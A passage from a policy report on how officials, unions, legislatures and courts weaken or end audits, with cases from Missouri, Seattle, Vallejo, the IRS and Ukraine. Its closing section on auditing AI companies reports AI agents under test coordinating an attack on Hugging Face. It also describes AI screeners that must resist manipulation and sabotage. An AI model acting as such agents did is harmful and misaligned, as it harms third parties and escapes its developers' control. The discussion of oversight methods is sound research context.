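Bailey's evidence was also weak. He wrote to Microsoft even though his own announcement does not list its chatbot, Copilot, among those that ranked Trump last. The Verge traced the test to a conservative website, which had reported that Copilot declined to rank the presidents. Bailey called the request a "straightforward historical question", but ranking presidents from best to worst requires judgement, and any full ranking puts someone last. He also raised the possible loss of a federal protection for platforms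 that host other people's content. That protection has never depended on political neutrality, and it may not cover a chatbot's own answers.

Two legal scholars told Platformer that the companies would probably win in court. They relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York official had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views. One of the scholars, Genevieve Lakier, said that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not use the threat of it to change how private companies rank a president. Missouri had sued the federal government for pressuring social networks over what their users posted.

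No lawsuit over the rankings seems to have followed, and Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI. But Evelyn Douek, the other scholar, said that winning in court is often not the main aim of such letters. The documents may contain embarrassing messages, so a company may prefer to adjust its product quietly. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. No public evidence shows that they changed their chatbots' answers because of the letters, though outsiders would struggle to detect such a change.

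The chatbots had not audited anyone, because they had collected no records and used no stated measure, and they might have given a different ranking if asked the same question the next day. Bailey had only an opinion to dispute, whereas an official can correct an audit by pointing to a wrong figure. The letters are therefore better evidence of what officials may do when software criticises a president than of how they would respond to a careful audit.

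### Laws that correct an audit

A good way to judge a legal challenge is to ask whether a corrected audit could continue if the challenge succeeded. In Houston it could, because the settlement still allowed the district to use scores that teachers could check. A French website that corrected every mistake in its figures would still break the law. In Missouri, it is hard to say what the companies could have corrected other than Trump's place in the ranking.

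France could have dealt with most of the judges' complaints without a ban. A judge who rejects 24 of 40 applications has a rate of 60%, but with so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere between about 45% and 75%. With 400 cases, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. A law could require a minimum number of cases, a published method and a record of who else sat on each panel. It could also give judges a few weeks to correct the figures before publication and let those facing threats withhold their names. These rules would not stop litigants from looking for a favourable judge, so courts would still need to assign cases at random where they can.

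Houston could have let an independent expert confidentially recalculate disputed scores, which would have protected SAS's code and given teachers a real chance to find errors. A supplier that refused even this would probably lose the contract, but the district could buy a different system.

Fair procedures can also stop an audit if every flag requires a full hearing. The expenses checker in the previous section produced 585 flags. At two hours each, hearings would take 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person, and a party with good lawyers could make each hearing last longer. A more practical procedure gives everyone notice, the evidence and a short deadline for a written reply, and reserves hearings for people who face a penalty and still dispute the facts.

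## Cancelling the contract or cutting the budget

People who control an audit's contract or budget can often stop it without giving reasons or waiting for a judge, both of which a court challenge requires. A police department can cancel software with a letter or let a one-year contract run out, as Aurora did. Several local governments in China stopped using Zero Trust.

The person who holds the contract may end the audit even if they like it. A police chief, for example, relies on officers to work overtime, stay in the job and go along with other reforms. If a long dispute with the union would hurt the chief more than the audit helps, the chief is better off cancelling. A credible threat of a dispute is enough, so the union loses almost nothing. The residents who would have gained from better policing are scattered, and most never knew the software existed.

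### Seattle's contract, by date

The Seattle Police Department hired Truleo in 2021 to analyse the audio from officers' body cameras. The city council had refused to fund the software, so the department paid from a discretionary fund, according to Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*. The newsroom Open Vallejo obtained records showing that in December 2022 the department planned to renew the contract for two more years. It did so on 15 January 2023, for $400,000.

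On 23 January an officer driving 74 miles an hour to an overdose call struck and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old graduate student. Daniel Auderer, vice president of the officers' union, the Seattle Police Officers Guild, went to check whether the driver was impaired. On his way home he phoned the union's president, Mike Solan, and his body camera recorded him laughing about the death and saying that Kandula "had limited value". Auderer later said he was mocking the arguments city lawyers would use to reduce a settlement.

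A week later, on 30 January, Axios' *New AI tool instantly analyzes police bodycam footage* (2023) described Truleo's product to a national audience, and according to Carter the story mentioned Seattle as a user. GeekWire, a technology news site, followed on 3 February with an article focused on Seattle. Solan confronted the police chief, Adrian Diaz, and later told a radio host that he was "irate", that officers felt spied on, and that the department ended the contract the same day. The department's records date the cancellation to 7 February, 23 days after the renewal. The department had spent $220,500 on the contract and had recovered none of it by March.

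### What the dates can prove

The department's first explanation, which its analytics director gave to Axios, was that it had dropped the project "in light of reactions" to the two articles (*Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage*, 2023). Those reactions included a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington that police could use such software to surveil the civilians they film. In September, after the recording of Auderer became public, the department added that the union had complained to the city's labour relations board and that the council had seemed uninterested.

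Diaz also gave reporters a technical reason. In FOX 13 Seattle's *‘There's not much I can say, but I can listen’*, he said the software could not tell an officer's voice from a suspect's, though Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, had told Axios that it could. Diaz acknowledged that the union and many other officers had objected. These reasons can all be true, and the department's own account leaves little doubt that the union's objection mattered.

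A more serious suspicion is that the union wanted to hide the recording. Truleo puts a "risk" label on recordings that contain certain words, including "dead", which Auderer had used. The co-chair of Seattle's Community Police Commission called the timing suspicious. But the recording could have been a motive only if someone pushing for cancellation knew it existed.

Auderer didn't know he was being recorded while he was talking. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Disciplinary Action Report* (2024), he "apparently realized" three seconds after his last remark, when his hand jerked from the steering wheel to switch the camera off. So he may have known about the recording during the two weeks before the cancellation. No public evidence shows that he told Solan about it or that either man raised it with Diaz, who denied any connection.

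Cancelling the contract would also have been an unreliable way to hide the recording, because the department still had the file. Truleo's customers normally send it audio every day, so if the Seattle pilot included Auderer's camera, the software had two weeks to flag the call before the contract ended. Cancellation could at most have stopped a supervisor from acting on the flag, and a supervisor might well have ignored a flag for the word "dead" on the night of a fatal crash. Staff found the recording months later while answering a public records request, and the department fired Auderer in July 2024.

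The news stories are enough to explain the timing. Solan had just learned that the department had been analysing his members' speech since 2021 without telling them. In Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023), he called this a change in working conditions that the department should have negotiated. The dates are strong evidence that publicity and union pressure ended the contract, but weak evidence that the recording did.

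The ACLU of Washington was pleased when the department dropped Truleo, but by September it found the decision troubling. The ACLU's privacy concern was sincere, but the department could have addressed it without cancelling the contract, for example by deleting civilians' speech from the transcripts and forbidding detectives to search them.

### The council tries to bring it back

In November 2023 the council tried to reverse the decision. An explanatory note in Seattle City Council's *Amendment Group B Packet* (2023) states that the measure would require the police to reinstate the contract with Truleo or hire a similar provider. But the binding text only prohibited the department from spending $250,000 of its budget on anything else, so it could comply by not spending the money. Michigan Public reported that, as of September 2024, the department had not gone back to Truleo.

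The same budget set aside $4.5 million, 18 times as much, for extra pay for officers who work at special events, under an agreement with the union. The City of Seattle justified another item in the budget by citing an "extreme shortage of police officers". Because the city was short of officers and had to pay them extra to work these events, it was in a poor position to impose an audit they disliked.

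### Vallejo's weaker evidence

In Vallejo, California, the reform-minded chief Shawny Williams also hired Truleo in 2021. Open Vallejo reports that the police union held a vote of no confidence in him as the work began. It says the union's lawyers sent him a grievance in January 2022 and told him to stop using the software. Williams offered to meet the union, but it remained opposed. In May his deputy, Jason Ta, told a Truleo executive that the union was "not fond of the idea".

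Ta oversaw the project. In September he stopped answering Truleo's emails for more than a month. In late October a company representative reminded him that supervisors had not reviewed some of the incidents the software had flagged. He replied that he would look soon. Within a week he was interim chief, and a month later he cancelled the contract.

The claim that he did so because the software was exposing bad conduct comes from messages that a Truleo employee sent from the company's Twitter account to a lawyer who was suing the city on behalf of several clients. Truleo had just lost a customer, and although the messages may still be true, the employee could have known Ta's reasons only if Ta or someone close to him had explained them. The emails are better evidence. They establish that the union objected and that flags went unread, though a new chief in a troubled department might not have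 had time to read them. The city did not comment.

The Vallejo union had also tried to stop the city from appointing an interim police auditor, again because the city had not consulted it first. The council had approved an independent auditor, but the city never put one in place. The union's resistance therefore went beyond the concern that software might mishear things.

### Two cancellations among about thirty customers

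Tassone said in 2023 that Seattle and Vallejo were the only agencies that had ever cancelled. About 30 were using Truleo in 2024, so roughly one customer in 16 had cancelled, or slightly more counting Aurora, which did not renew. New York's police department, the country's largest, had begun a pilot. The customer counts come from the company and don't include departments that never signed because their unions would have objected.

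Unions can also weaken an audit without ending it. Tassone told ProPublica that most of his customers kept their results secret because of pressure from unions and police managers. In Philadelphia, department policy forbids disciplining officers based on spot checks of their footage. The former head of the city's civilian oversight body said the union had pushed for this rule, and that the rule was worse than not requiring officers to use cameras.

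Police departments are still buying AI to analyse their footage. In November 2026 Sacramento renewed a contract with Axon, the largest American supplier of police cameras (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento’s $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*). But detectives can use software that searches footage as easily as supervisors can. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* warns that police increasingly use body cameras to investigate the public, although cities bought them largely to hold officers to account. So the spread of AI video tools doesn't show that more officers are being audited.

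### AI picks the largest partnerships

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs its own software for selecting audit targets, but Congress decides how much the agency can spend acting on the results. In September 2023 the IRS announced that AI would help it choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships to audit. According to Above the Law's *The IRS Will Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023), these partnerships would have average assets of more than $10 billion and include hedge funds, property investors and large law firms.

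A partnership pays no tax on its income. It passes profits and losses on to its partners, who may be other partnerships, so an examiner may have to follow the money through many layers. The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, reviewed the plan. According to its report, *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in 2023, while the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%.

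Tax specialists specified which kinds of transaction the model should treat as risky. The model then analysed 282,884 returns for 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. Staff narrowed these to 150 from a range of industries, then to 78, and later added four partnerships with related transactions. The IRS ran the model only once, so it missed 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023.

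By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92%) without changing the tax return. Audits that find nothing probably finish sooner than disputed ones, so this figure may fall, though not below 40% (33 of 82). Earlier methods did little better, with more than 80% of audits of large partnerships from 2010 to 2018 also changing nothing (GovExec, 2023). Some of those partnerships were surely honest, but others may have been too complicated for the examiners to understand.

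The IRS also wrote to 483 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies in their balance sheets. It got no answer from 163 and rejected the answers from 182, then decided in April 2024 not to examine any of these 345. The agency generally has three years to examine a return and avoids starting with less than one year left. It passed that point while its staff reviewed each reply twice, one review after the other.

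### Did the partnerships cause the cuts?

In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS an extra $79.4 billion, including $45.6 billion for enforcement until 2031. It then took back $1.4 billion in 2023, $20.2 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and $11.7 billion in 2026. Enforcement lost $41.8 billion, leaving about 8% of its original funding from the 2022 law.

The AI plan cannot have caused the first two cuts. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in July 2023, two months before the IRS announced the plan, that $1.4 billion had already been lost and that there was an agreement to remove a further $20 billion. The 2025 cut was the same size as the 2024 cut, which suggests that legislators repeated an earlier decision. Only the last two cuts came late enough to be retaliation against the new audits, and there is no evidence for this besides their timing.

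The staff losses also resulted from cuts the president ordered across the federal government. The programme that audits partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by December through resignation offers, retirements and dismissals.

Wealthy partners may also have opposed the money from the beginning, which is harder to rule out. The IRS had made large partnerships a priority after it received the funds, so their owners had a reason to want the funding cut before anyone mentioned AI. Proving that they influenced the cuts would take lobbying records or testimony from the legislators involved, and TIGTA did not investigate motives. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes the cuts, supporters say the agency should do more with less. The group reports that the administration proposed an 18% cut in enforcement spending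 and that a House bill would cut more.

The largest partnerships benefited whether or not they lobbied. With its original funding, the IRS expected to examine 1% of large partnerships for the 2026 tax year, or about 4,700 of a projected 469,800. At the recent rate of less than 0.1%, it would examine fewer than 470.

Fewer audits may also keep the software inaccurate. GAO criticised the IRS for building its selection models on unrepresentative samples and having no plan to learn from audit results. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) makes a similar point about using those results. If the agency examines only a few hundred large partnerships, it has few audits to learn from, and its critics can then cite the poor results as a reason for further cuts.

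### Making an audit harder to end

A city could move the contract from the police chief to an inspector general or a civilian oversight office, which depends much less on officers' goodwill. That office would also need a right to the recordings. In Seattle, the Office of Police Accountability and the inspector general still had no subpoena power in December 2025, which was Councilmember Saka's main objection to the new police union agreement (Seattle City Council, *Public Safety Committee Vice Chair Saka announces opposition to new police contract*, 2025). *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* proposes that the public should own the footage. A chief could not then end an audit by withholding it, though the people officers film would need strong privacy protections.

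The office would also need its own budget. Seattle's accountability office gets its money through the police department's budget, and in the City of Seattle's *2023-2024 Adopted Mid-Biennial Adjustments*, the council asked officials how to separate the two budgets.

Funding for several years protects an audit from neglect. In Aurora, a contract that continued until the council voted to stop it would at least have forced a public decision. Barring that vote until an independent evaluation is published would be better still. But the IRS had money until 2031, and Congress still took most of it back, so long-term funding does little against a determined legislature. The money also has to pay for people to follow up flags, or the audit's findings may go unanswered or be rejected, as the 345 letters were.

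Telling unions about a system before launch is the easiest way to protect it. Tassone blamed both cancellations on departments that had not talked to their unions first. He had an interest in blaming his customers instead of his product, but Solan made much the same complaint. "All we're asking is just let us know about it", he said in an interview quoted in Hoffman's *Seattle Police Department busted using AI software to 'spy' on officers*. Skipping this step can also be unlawful. Police Magazine's *Oklahoma City Removes Body Cameras from Officers After Policy Dispute with Union* (2016) reports that the city had to suspend its cameras after an arbitrator found that part of its policy broke the union contract.

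Early notice gives opponents time to organise, and negotiation can produce a rule like Philadelphia's. A city can reduce that risk by consulting officers about errors, privacy and their right to reply, while insisting that confirmed flags can lead to discipline.

A secret launch can also damage trust long after the audit ends. In 2025, two years after the Seattle police department cancelled Truleo, many officers suspected that the city had used AI to find an old recording of a colleague mocking a radio advertisement. Seattle Red reported that emails showed a civilian manager had pointed out the recording before its release under a public records request, and that the department's lawyer said nobody had used AI to find it.

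## Ukraine's automated checks on officials' wealth, 2016 to 2026

Ukraine's automated audit of officials' wealth has met nearly every response described so far. Since 2016, people who stood to lose from it have delayed it, allegedly falsified its results, had its powers struck down in court and suspended it during a war. It still runs, and now processes more than 600,000 declarations a year.

Ukrainian officials used to write out their wealth declarations by hand and give them to their own human resources department, which rarely reviewed them and usually kept them from the public, according to the World Bank's *Enhancing Government Effectiveness and Transparency*. After the revolution of 2013–14, a new law moved the declarations online and created the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) to check them. Officials must list their own and their family's homes, land, vehicles, companies,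 securities, income, savings, gifts and expensive belongings.

### How the software ranks officials

The agency's software compares each declaration with state registers of property, land, vehicles, companies, taxpayers and inheritances (NACP, 2023). It also applies formulas to detect wealth that an official's income cannot explain. Each discrepancy has a weight, and the software adds up the weights to get a risk rating. It ranks all the declarations, and staff fully check those with the highest ratings. They also check some that journalists, citizens or investigators have reported.

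The weights therefore largely determine who faces a full check. The last set the agency published dates from September 2020. *Logical and arithmetic control of declarations*, a joint analysis by Transparency International Ukraine and another campaign group, found serious faults in it. Real estate added 100 points only if its total value exceeded UAH 100 million. Two or more watches also added 100, and two or more pieces of jewellery added 70. A conflict between a declaration and the state registers added only 20 points for the official's own property and 20 for the family's.

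Suppose one official declares real estate worth UAH 99 million (about $3.5 million at the time), and the registers contradict what he declared for both himself and his wife. If no other rule applies, his rating is 40. A colleague who honestly declares two expensive watches and two pieces of jewellery gets 170 and goes ahead of him in the queue. No register records who owns a watch, so the colleague could have avoided all 170 points by leaving them out.

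The agency had a reason to change the weights, because the previous rules, from 2018, marked about 280,000 declarations as risky, far more than its staff could check. It raised most of the thresholds, some of them tenfold. But an agency that ranks declarations can limit its workload by starting at the top and checking only as many as its staff can handle. High thresholds make the ranking less precise, because an official with no property and one with UAH 99 million of it both score zero. TI Ukraine proposed several thresholds for each type of asset, with a higher weight at each. The low weight for register conflicts is easier to defend, since the registers were incomplete and probably caused many of the conflicts.

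### A late start and an alleged cover-up

The agency first opened the online register in August 2016 without the required security certificate, which raised doubts about whether prosecutors could use the declarations in court. It reopened the register in September with the certificate. By the end of October, more than 100,000 senior officials had filed, and journalists were reporting on the large amounts of cash many of them kept. Publication was useful even before anyone had automated the checks. The OECD's *Fostering a Culture of Integrity in Ukraine* credits public declarations with helping civil society and specialised anti-corruption bodies find unexplained wealth.

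The automated check took much longer. The European Union had made it a condition of the last €600 million of a loan programme, and in December 2017 the European Commission decided not to pay. The missing software was only part of the reason, because Ukraine had missed four conditions, including one on timber exports. But the government let the payment go when it could have met at least the software condition by making the agency finish the program.

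A month earlier, Hanna Solomatina, who ran the agency's department for checking declarations, had alleged that staff were falsifying the checks. She said they were following instructions from the presidential administration to clear people loyal to the president and look for faults in critics' declarations. The agency's head, Natalia Korchak, denied it. Solomatina took her evidence to the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), a separate body that investigates senior officials, but prosecutors moved the case to the security service, which answers to the president. The allegation remains unproven. If true, people who already controlled the auditor used it selectively and did not need bribes to do so.

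Software ranking makes this kind of favouritism harder because staff no longer choose whom to check first, although they still decide what a full check finds. The agency eventually put the software into operation with help from the United Nations Development Programme (НАЗК, *Система логічного та арифметичного контролю декларацій введена в експлуатацію*, 2022). In early 2020 a new head, Oleksandr Novikov, replaced the board that had led the agency since its start.

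### The court rules on its own auditor

On 27 October 2020, at the request of 47 members of parliament, the Constitutional Court voided most of the agency's powers to check declarations. It also struck down the criminal offence of filing a false declaration, ruling that criminal punishment was excessive.

The agency responded the same day with *Corrupt practices in Ukraine win at the highest level* (NACP, 2020). It stated that one of the judges who heard the case had filed a declaration containing UAH 3.6 million of inaccurate information, and that another's declarations were wrong by UAH 615,000 for 2018 and UAH 754,000 for 2019. The agency argued that both had a conflict of interest and should not have taken part. It had earlier accused two other judges on the court of failing to report significant changes in their wealth.

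Every Ukrainian judge files a declaration, so any court would have had some stake in the outcome. But a judge in whose declaration the agency has already found violations has far more to gain from voiding its powers than a judge who has only filed one.

The court based its argument on judicial independence. It accepted that officials must declare their income, but considered the agency an executive body that could use its checks to put pressure on judges. This worry was reasonable, because an agency has some power over judges if it can announce, on the day of an unwelcome ruling, that two of them filed false declarations.

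The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, assessed the argument in a December 2020 opinion, and the Constitutional Court of Ukraine later published the relevant part. The Commission mainly objected that the reasoning covered only judges, while the ruling removed the agency's powers over every official. It concluded that parliament should restore the powers over all other officials and needed to change the rules only for judges.

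The Commission thought the risk of abuse called for safeguards but did not justify ending the checks, even for judges. No international standard requires a separate system for judges, and most countries in the region use an outside body. The agency could only establish facts. A court or a judicial council decided what to do about them, and the Constitutional Court decided disciplinary cases against its own judges. Some of those judges said that the agency's officers had abused their powers. The Commission replied that this would be a matter for complaints against those officers.

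The Venice Commission suggested letting judges complain to a court, or having the agency report regularly to a judicial body. The best candidate to receive the reports was the commission that vets judges, but it had not existed since November 2019. Parliament had dissolved it, and the Constitutional Court had then struck down the law meant to replace it. The Venice Commission advised against giving the reports to the Constitutional Court because of the unresolved conflict of interest. When the court published the Venice Commission's opinion, it said that it accepted the criticism and would take it into account.

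### Seven weeks without powers

The ruling stopped more than a hundred NABU investigations by abolishing the offence under investigation. Protesters gathered outside the court. The government ordered the agency to reopen the public register, and President Volodymyr Zelensky proposed dismissing all the court's judges, which would have damaged judicial independence more than the agency's checks had. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to Ukraine, called the declarations "a critical step forward", according to Ukrinform's *IMF reacts to Constitutional Court’s decision*.

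Parliament restored the criminal offence on 4 December and the agency's powers on 15 December, with extra safeguards for judges. The new offence carried no prison sentence until parliament added one in mid-2021.

The agency lost its powers for only seven weeks, but the court ruling permanently protected people who had already filed false declarations. A new criminal law cannot apply to earlier acts, so their cases stayed closed.

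### War closes the register

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, parliament let officials postpone their declarations, and the agency closed the public register. Both steps had good reasons, since officials in occupied towns could not be expected to file and a soldier's published address could help the enemy. But the postponement also covered officials who were neither fighting nor near the front.

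In March 2023 the IMF agreed to lend Ukraine $15.6 billion. The loan's conditions required officials who were not mobilised or taking part in the fighting to resume filing declarations by the end of July, according to Ukrainian News' *IMF obliges Ukraine to resume electronic declaration in 4 months*. Parliament missed the deadline. In September it restored the declarations but voted to keep the register closed to the public for another year. More than 80,000 people signed a petition asking Zelensky to veto the bill. He did, and parliament quickly passed a version that opened the register.

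Full checks of the declarations for 2021 to 2023 did not effectively begin until January 2024. Komersant's *Enrichment in the Shadow of Mobilization*, an opinion piece, calls 2022 and 2023 a key gap in the oversight of the offices that conscript soldiers. Officials there could make a fortune selling exemptions, and for nearly two years no one was checking what they bought. They did have to account for those years later, so the suspension only delayed the audit. It also meant that about 2.5 million declarations, covering three years, arrived within a few months.

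### Clearing 240,000 declarations automatically

The agency dealt with the backlog by letting software clear the declarations with the lowest risk ratings. In 2023 it planned to clear up to 30% of them this way. Главком's *НАЗК підбило підсумки перевірки декларацій за 2025 рік* (2026) reports that 244,659 of the 607,708 eligible declarations for 2025 (40%) passed, about the same share as the year before.

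The agency warns that passing the check does not prove that a declaration is complete or true. The software can check a declared flat against the property register, but it cannot verify cash kept at home, a house abroad or a cryptocurrency account. According to TI Ukraine, declarations containing such assets have passed, and so have declarations from people who later became suspects or faced confiscation, including a former deputy environment minister and a former deputy director of the State Bureau of Investigations.

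Officials can also copy data from the state registers into their declarations. They requested over 1.17 million extracts from the registers while preparing their 2025 declarations. Copying helps honest officials avoid mistakes, but it weakens the check, because the software then compares the registers with data taken from them. An official who accepts the suggested entries and leaves out everything the state does not know about has a good chance of passing.

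This is harmful mainly because people may misunderstand the result. *Автоматизована перевірка декларацій* (2025) explains that the public register marks these declarations as having passed an automated check. A voter could easily take that to mean the official has done nothing wrong, when the check only tests the paperwork.

### The scoring rules disappear

Since 2021 the agency has kept its scoring rules secret. Fifteen organisations, including the agency's own Public Council, objected in a statement published by TI Ukraine. They argued that Ukrainian law allows a public body to withhold information only if disclosure would harm a protected interest more than it would benefit the public, and that withholding the rules did not meet this test. International auditors also found no legal basis for the secrecy. The agency made the secrecy stricter in 2024.

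Anyone who read the 2020 rules could see that property worth UAH 99 million scored zero, so the agency has a case for hiding its thresholds. But publishing the rules also let outsiders discover how little a conflict with the registers counted. Nobody outside the agency can now tell whether it has fixed this, and Solomatina's allegation is a reason not to rely on the agency's word.

TI Ukraine raises similar doubts about lifestyle monitoring, in which staff compare how officials live with what they earn. The agency found no violations in the case of Illia Vitiuk, a former head of cybersecurity at the security service, and refused to disclose the expert conclusions behind that result. In September 2025 NABU told Vitiuk that it suspected him of illicit enrichment and false declaration. The security service called this revenge for its arrests of NABU staff. Whoever is right, NABU's investigation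 gave the public a way to question a result that the agency would not explain.

The IMF's recommendations include a compromise that would let independent experts examine the scoring settings under a confidentiality agreement (NACP, *IMF experts have set out recommendations*, 2026).

### The position in late 2026

The agency completed 970 full checks in 2025 and found inaccurate information in 505 of them, according to NACP (2026). That is about one full check for every 600 declarations filed in a year. In the first seven months of 2026, it completed 489 full checks and found violations in 486 (NACP, *Full verification of declarations*, 2026).

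The second result implies a precision of 99% only if small violations count. The agency found signs of false information serious enough for administrative or criminal proceedings in 283 of the 489, or 58%. The equivalent share in 2025 was 52%, roughly consistent with TI Ukraine's complaint that half of the declarations selected for a full check show no sign of an offence. A precision of 50–60% would still be very good for an audit of this size, though it is partly due to tips from journalists and investigators.

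Full checks can also miss a lot. The first check on Tetiana Krupa, who headed a regional commission that assesses disabilities, found no criminal wrongdoing. The agency repeated the check after a public scandal, and NACP put the violations at almost UAH 35 million in a 2025 headline.

Few findings have serious consequences. TI Ukraine cites 358 criminal cases opened over false declarations in 2024, 20 of which reached court. Dozens of other officials received fines of about €350. Those caught are often junior, as in China. Мінфін's *Депутати місцевих рад, поліція та ТЦК* (2026) reports that most of the violations in 2026 were in declarations from local government, followed by the police, state companies and conscription offices. That may be partly because there are more of these officials, but TI Ukraine thinks the agency spends too much of its limited capacity on people who pose little risk.

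The IMF agreed, and as a condition of its loan it required new selection rules that put senior officials first. The deadline was June 2026, later extended to September. The agency signed an order on 23 September that took effect on 2 October, according to ЮРЛІГА's *З 2 жовтня діє оновлений порядок відбору декларацій для повної перевірки*. The order sorts declarations into priority tiers and clarifies which ones are exempt. It is too early to tell whether more ministers will face full checks as a result.

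Access to the data is widening in some ways and narrowing in others. In November the agency added tools for comparing declarations and gave journalists and analysts wider access, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Декларації посадовців тепер можна порівнювати між собою в реєстрі НАЗК* (2026). According to a headline on the same news site, more than a thousand people from the security service had closed their declarations to the public. The government also wants to keep some defence and security officials' declarations closed until a year after martial law ends (Кабінет Міністрів України's *Безпека захисників та їхніх родин*). Protecting people from Russian attacks is a good reason to hide their addresses, but a weaker reason to hide the total value of what they own.

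### What kept the audit alive

Ukrainian officials could change the law, the agency's leadership and the rules of the audit, but they could not control the country's foreign lenders. Such outside leverage makes an audit more expensive to end. In the first section's example, ten officials with 60 each at stake could share the cost of a repeal that took 300 in lobbying and favours. Suppose a lender threatens to withhold 1,000 from the budget if the repeal passes. Taxpayers would bear most of that loss, so the officials may bear only a tenth of it. The repeal would then cost them 400 in total, which is still less than the 600 they are protecting. If the government cannot pay salaries without the loan, the officials may bear half of the loss. The repeal would then cost them 800 and no longer be worthwhile.

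This may be why the software was late in 2017 despite the threat of losing €600 million, while a much larger loan helped bring back the declarations in 2023, when Ukraine depended on foreign money to pay for everything except the war. The two cases differ in many other ways, and even in 2023 parliament missed the deadline.

Public pressure mattered as well as lenders' money. The IMF had asked for declarations to resume, but Ukrainians who signed the petition got the register opened. Protest was also important in 2020 and in July 2025. In the second case, parliament weakened the independence of NABU and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutors, then reversed the law within about ten days after protests and objections from the EU, which Ukraine hopes to join. Lenders can withhold money, but they need people in the country to notice quickly what parliament has done and embarrass it publicly.

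Rival agencies helped by giving people another place to take the audit's findings and complaints about the audit. While Korchak still led the agency, the IMF wanted NABU to verify declarations and bring cases to court, according to Ukrainian News' *IMF Wants NACB To Verify Information In Ukrainian Public Officials' Electronic Declarations*. But NABU could not protect Solomatina's case once prosecutors took it away.

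Lenders have been much better at restoring the audit's mandate than at improving its quality, probably because it is easier to see from Washington whether parliament has passed a law than whether staff check a minister's declaration properly. NACP's scoring rules have stayed secret through five years of foreign support, and TI Ukraine reports that the justice ministry let the agency heavily influence the criteria for its own external audit. By March 2026 the agency had not built a planned system to search registers and open sources for signs of corruption, according to its progress tracker. The plan called for raising about €1.4 million, a tiny fraction of the payment Ukraine lost in 2017.

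An agency can also game a lender's conditions. If donors count full checks, the agency can satisfy them most easily by checking junior officials with simple finances. The IMF now recommends judging the agency by its effect on corruption instead of by a fixed number of checks.

The new selection rules were the IMF programme's only anti-corruption condition that could directly delay payment if unmet, according to CPLR's *Ukraine's New Anti-Corruption Commitments Under the IMF Memorandum* (2026), an assessment by a Ukrainian legal policy centre. LB.ua's *МВФ наголосив на важливості боротьби з корупцією і збереженні незалежності антикорупційних інституцій* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an IMF team was in talks with the government about a further $1.6 billion and again stressed the independence of anti-corruption bodies. Now that the selection rules have been signed, the IMF would need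 a new condition to have the same influence over the secret settings or the external audit.

### Did officials become more honest?

Reports of late or missing declarations fell by more than 40% in a year, from about 9,500 in the 2025 campaign to just over 5,500 in 2026, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Кількість повідомлень про несвоєчасне декларування скоротилася на 40%* (2026). Not every report involves an offence, but the drop suggests that officials take the deadline seriously.

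There is much less evidence that officials have stopped enriching themselves. TI Ukraine thinks that even successful checks have a negligible deterrent effect. The IMF's *Ukraine* (2026) is more positive and finds that choosing declarations by risk has improved detection, but this doesn't show that illicit enrichment has fallen. Officials can also move money into cash, cryptocurrency or a relative's name, where the software cannot find it. More declarations would then pass the checks even if officials were no more honest.

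The agency selects high-risk declarations for full checks, so it cannot use the results to measure how honest officials are overall. Fully checking 100 randomly chosen declarations a year would solve most of this problem and take about a tenth of the agency's current capacity. A sample of that size could miss a small improvement, but it would probably show if the share of false declarations had halved.

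## How AI companies respond to scrutiny, and what AI auditors would face

People still do most of the outside checking of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. No known automated audit covers these companies the way Ukraine's covers its officials. Predictions about AI auditors therefore rely on analogies with audits of other powerful people and on how AI companies treat their current human auditors.

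AI already does some of the reading, though. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR, the non-profit that led the work, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the researchers had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to study and had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

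### Checking a company without seeing its secrets

Two proposals would let a machine inspect a company's secrets and tell people only the result. The first, in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), assumes that governments have agreed to ban some kinds of AI research. Companies capable of such research would have to pass all their code, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents, through an AI screener. The screener would look for banned work and report only its findings to human inspectors, who would not see the code itself. It might report, for example, that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm.

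Scher names two difficulties. Inspectors have to know that the right review happens every time it should, and the screener has to be competent, hard to manipulate and not inclined to sabotage the check. False flags are a third difficulty. If a company makes 10,000 code changes a week and the screener wrongly flags 0.5% of them, somebody would have to look at the code to clear 50 false flags a week. Scher also proposes stationing full-time human auditors inside the companies, as the US has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and they could clear these flags.

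*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a company's model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the company. It uses sealed hardware, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. The auditor loads an encrypted test into the sealed area, and the company loads its encrypted model. The hardware runs the test and publishes the score with digital fingerprints of the model and the test, signed with a key built into the chip. A user who later talks to the model through the same kind of hardware can get proof that it is the one that received that score.

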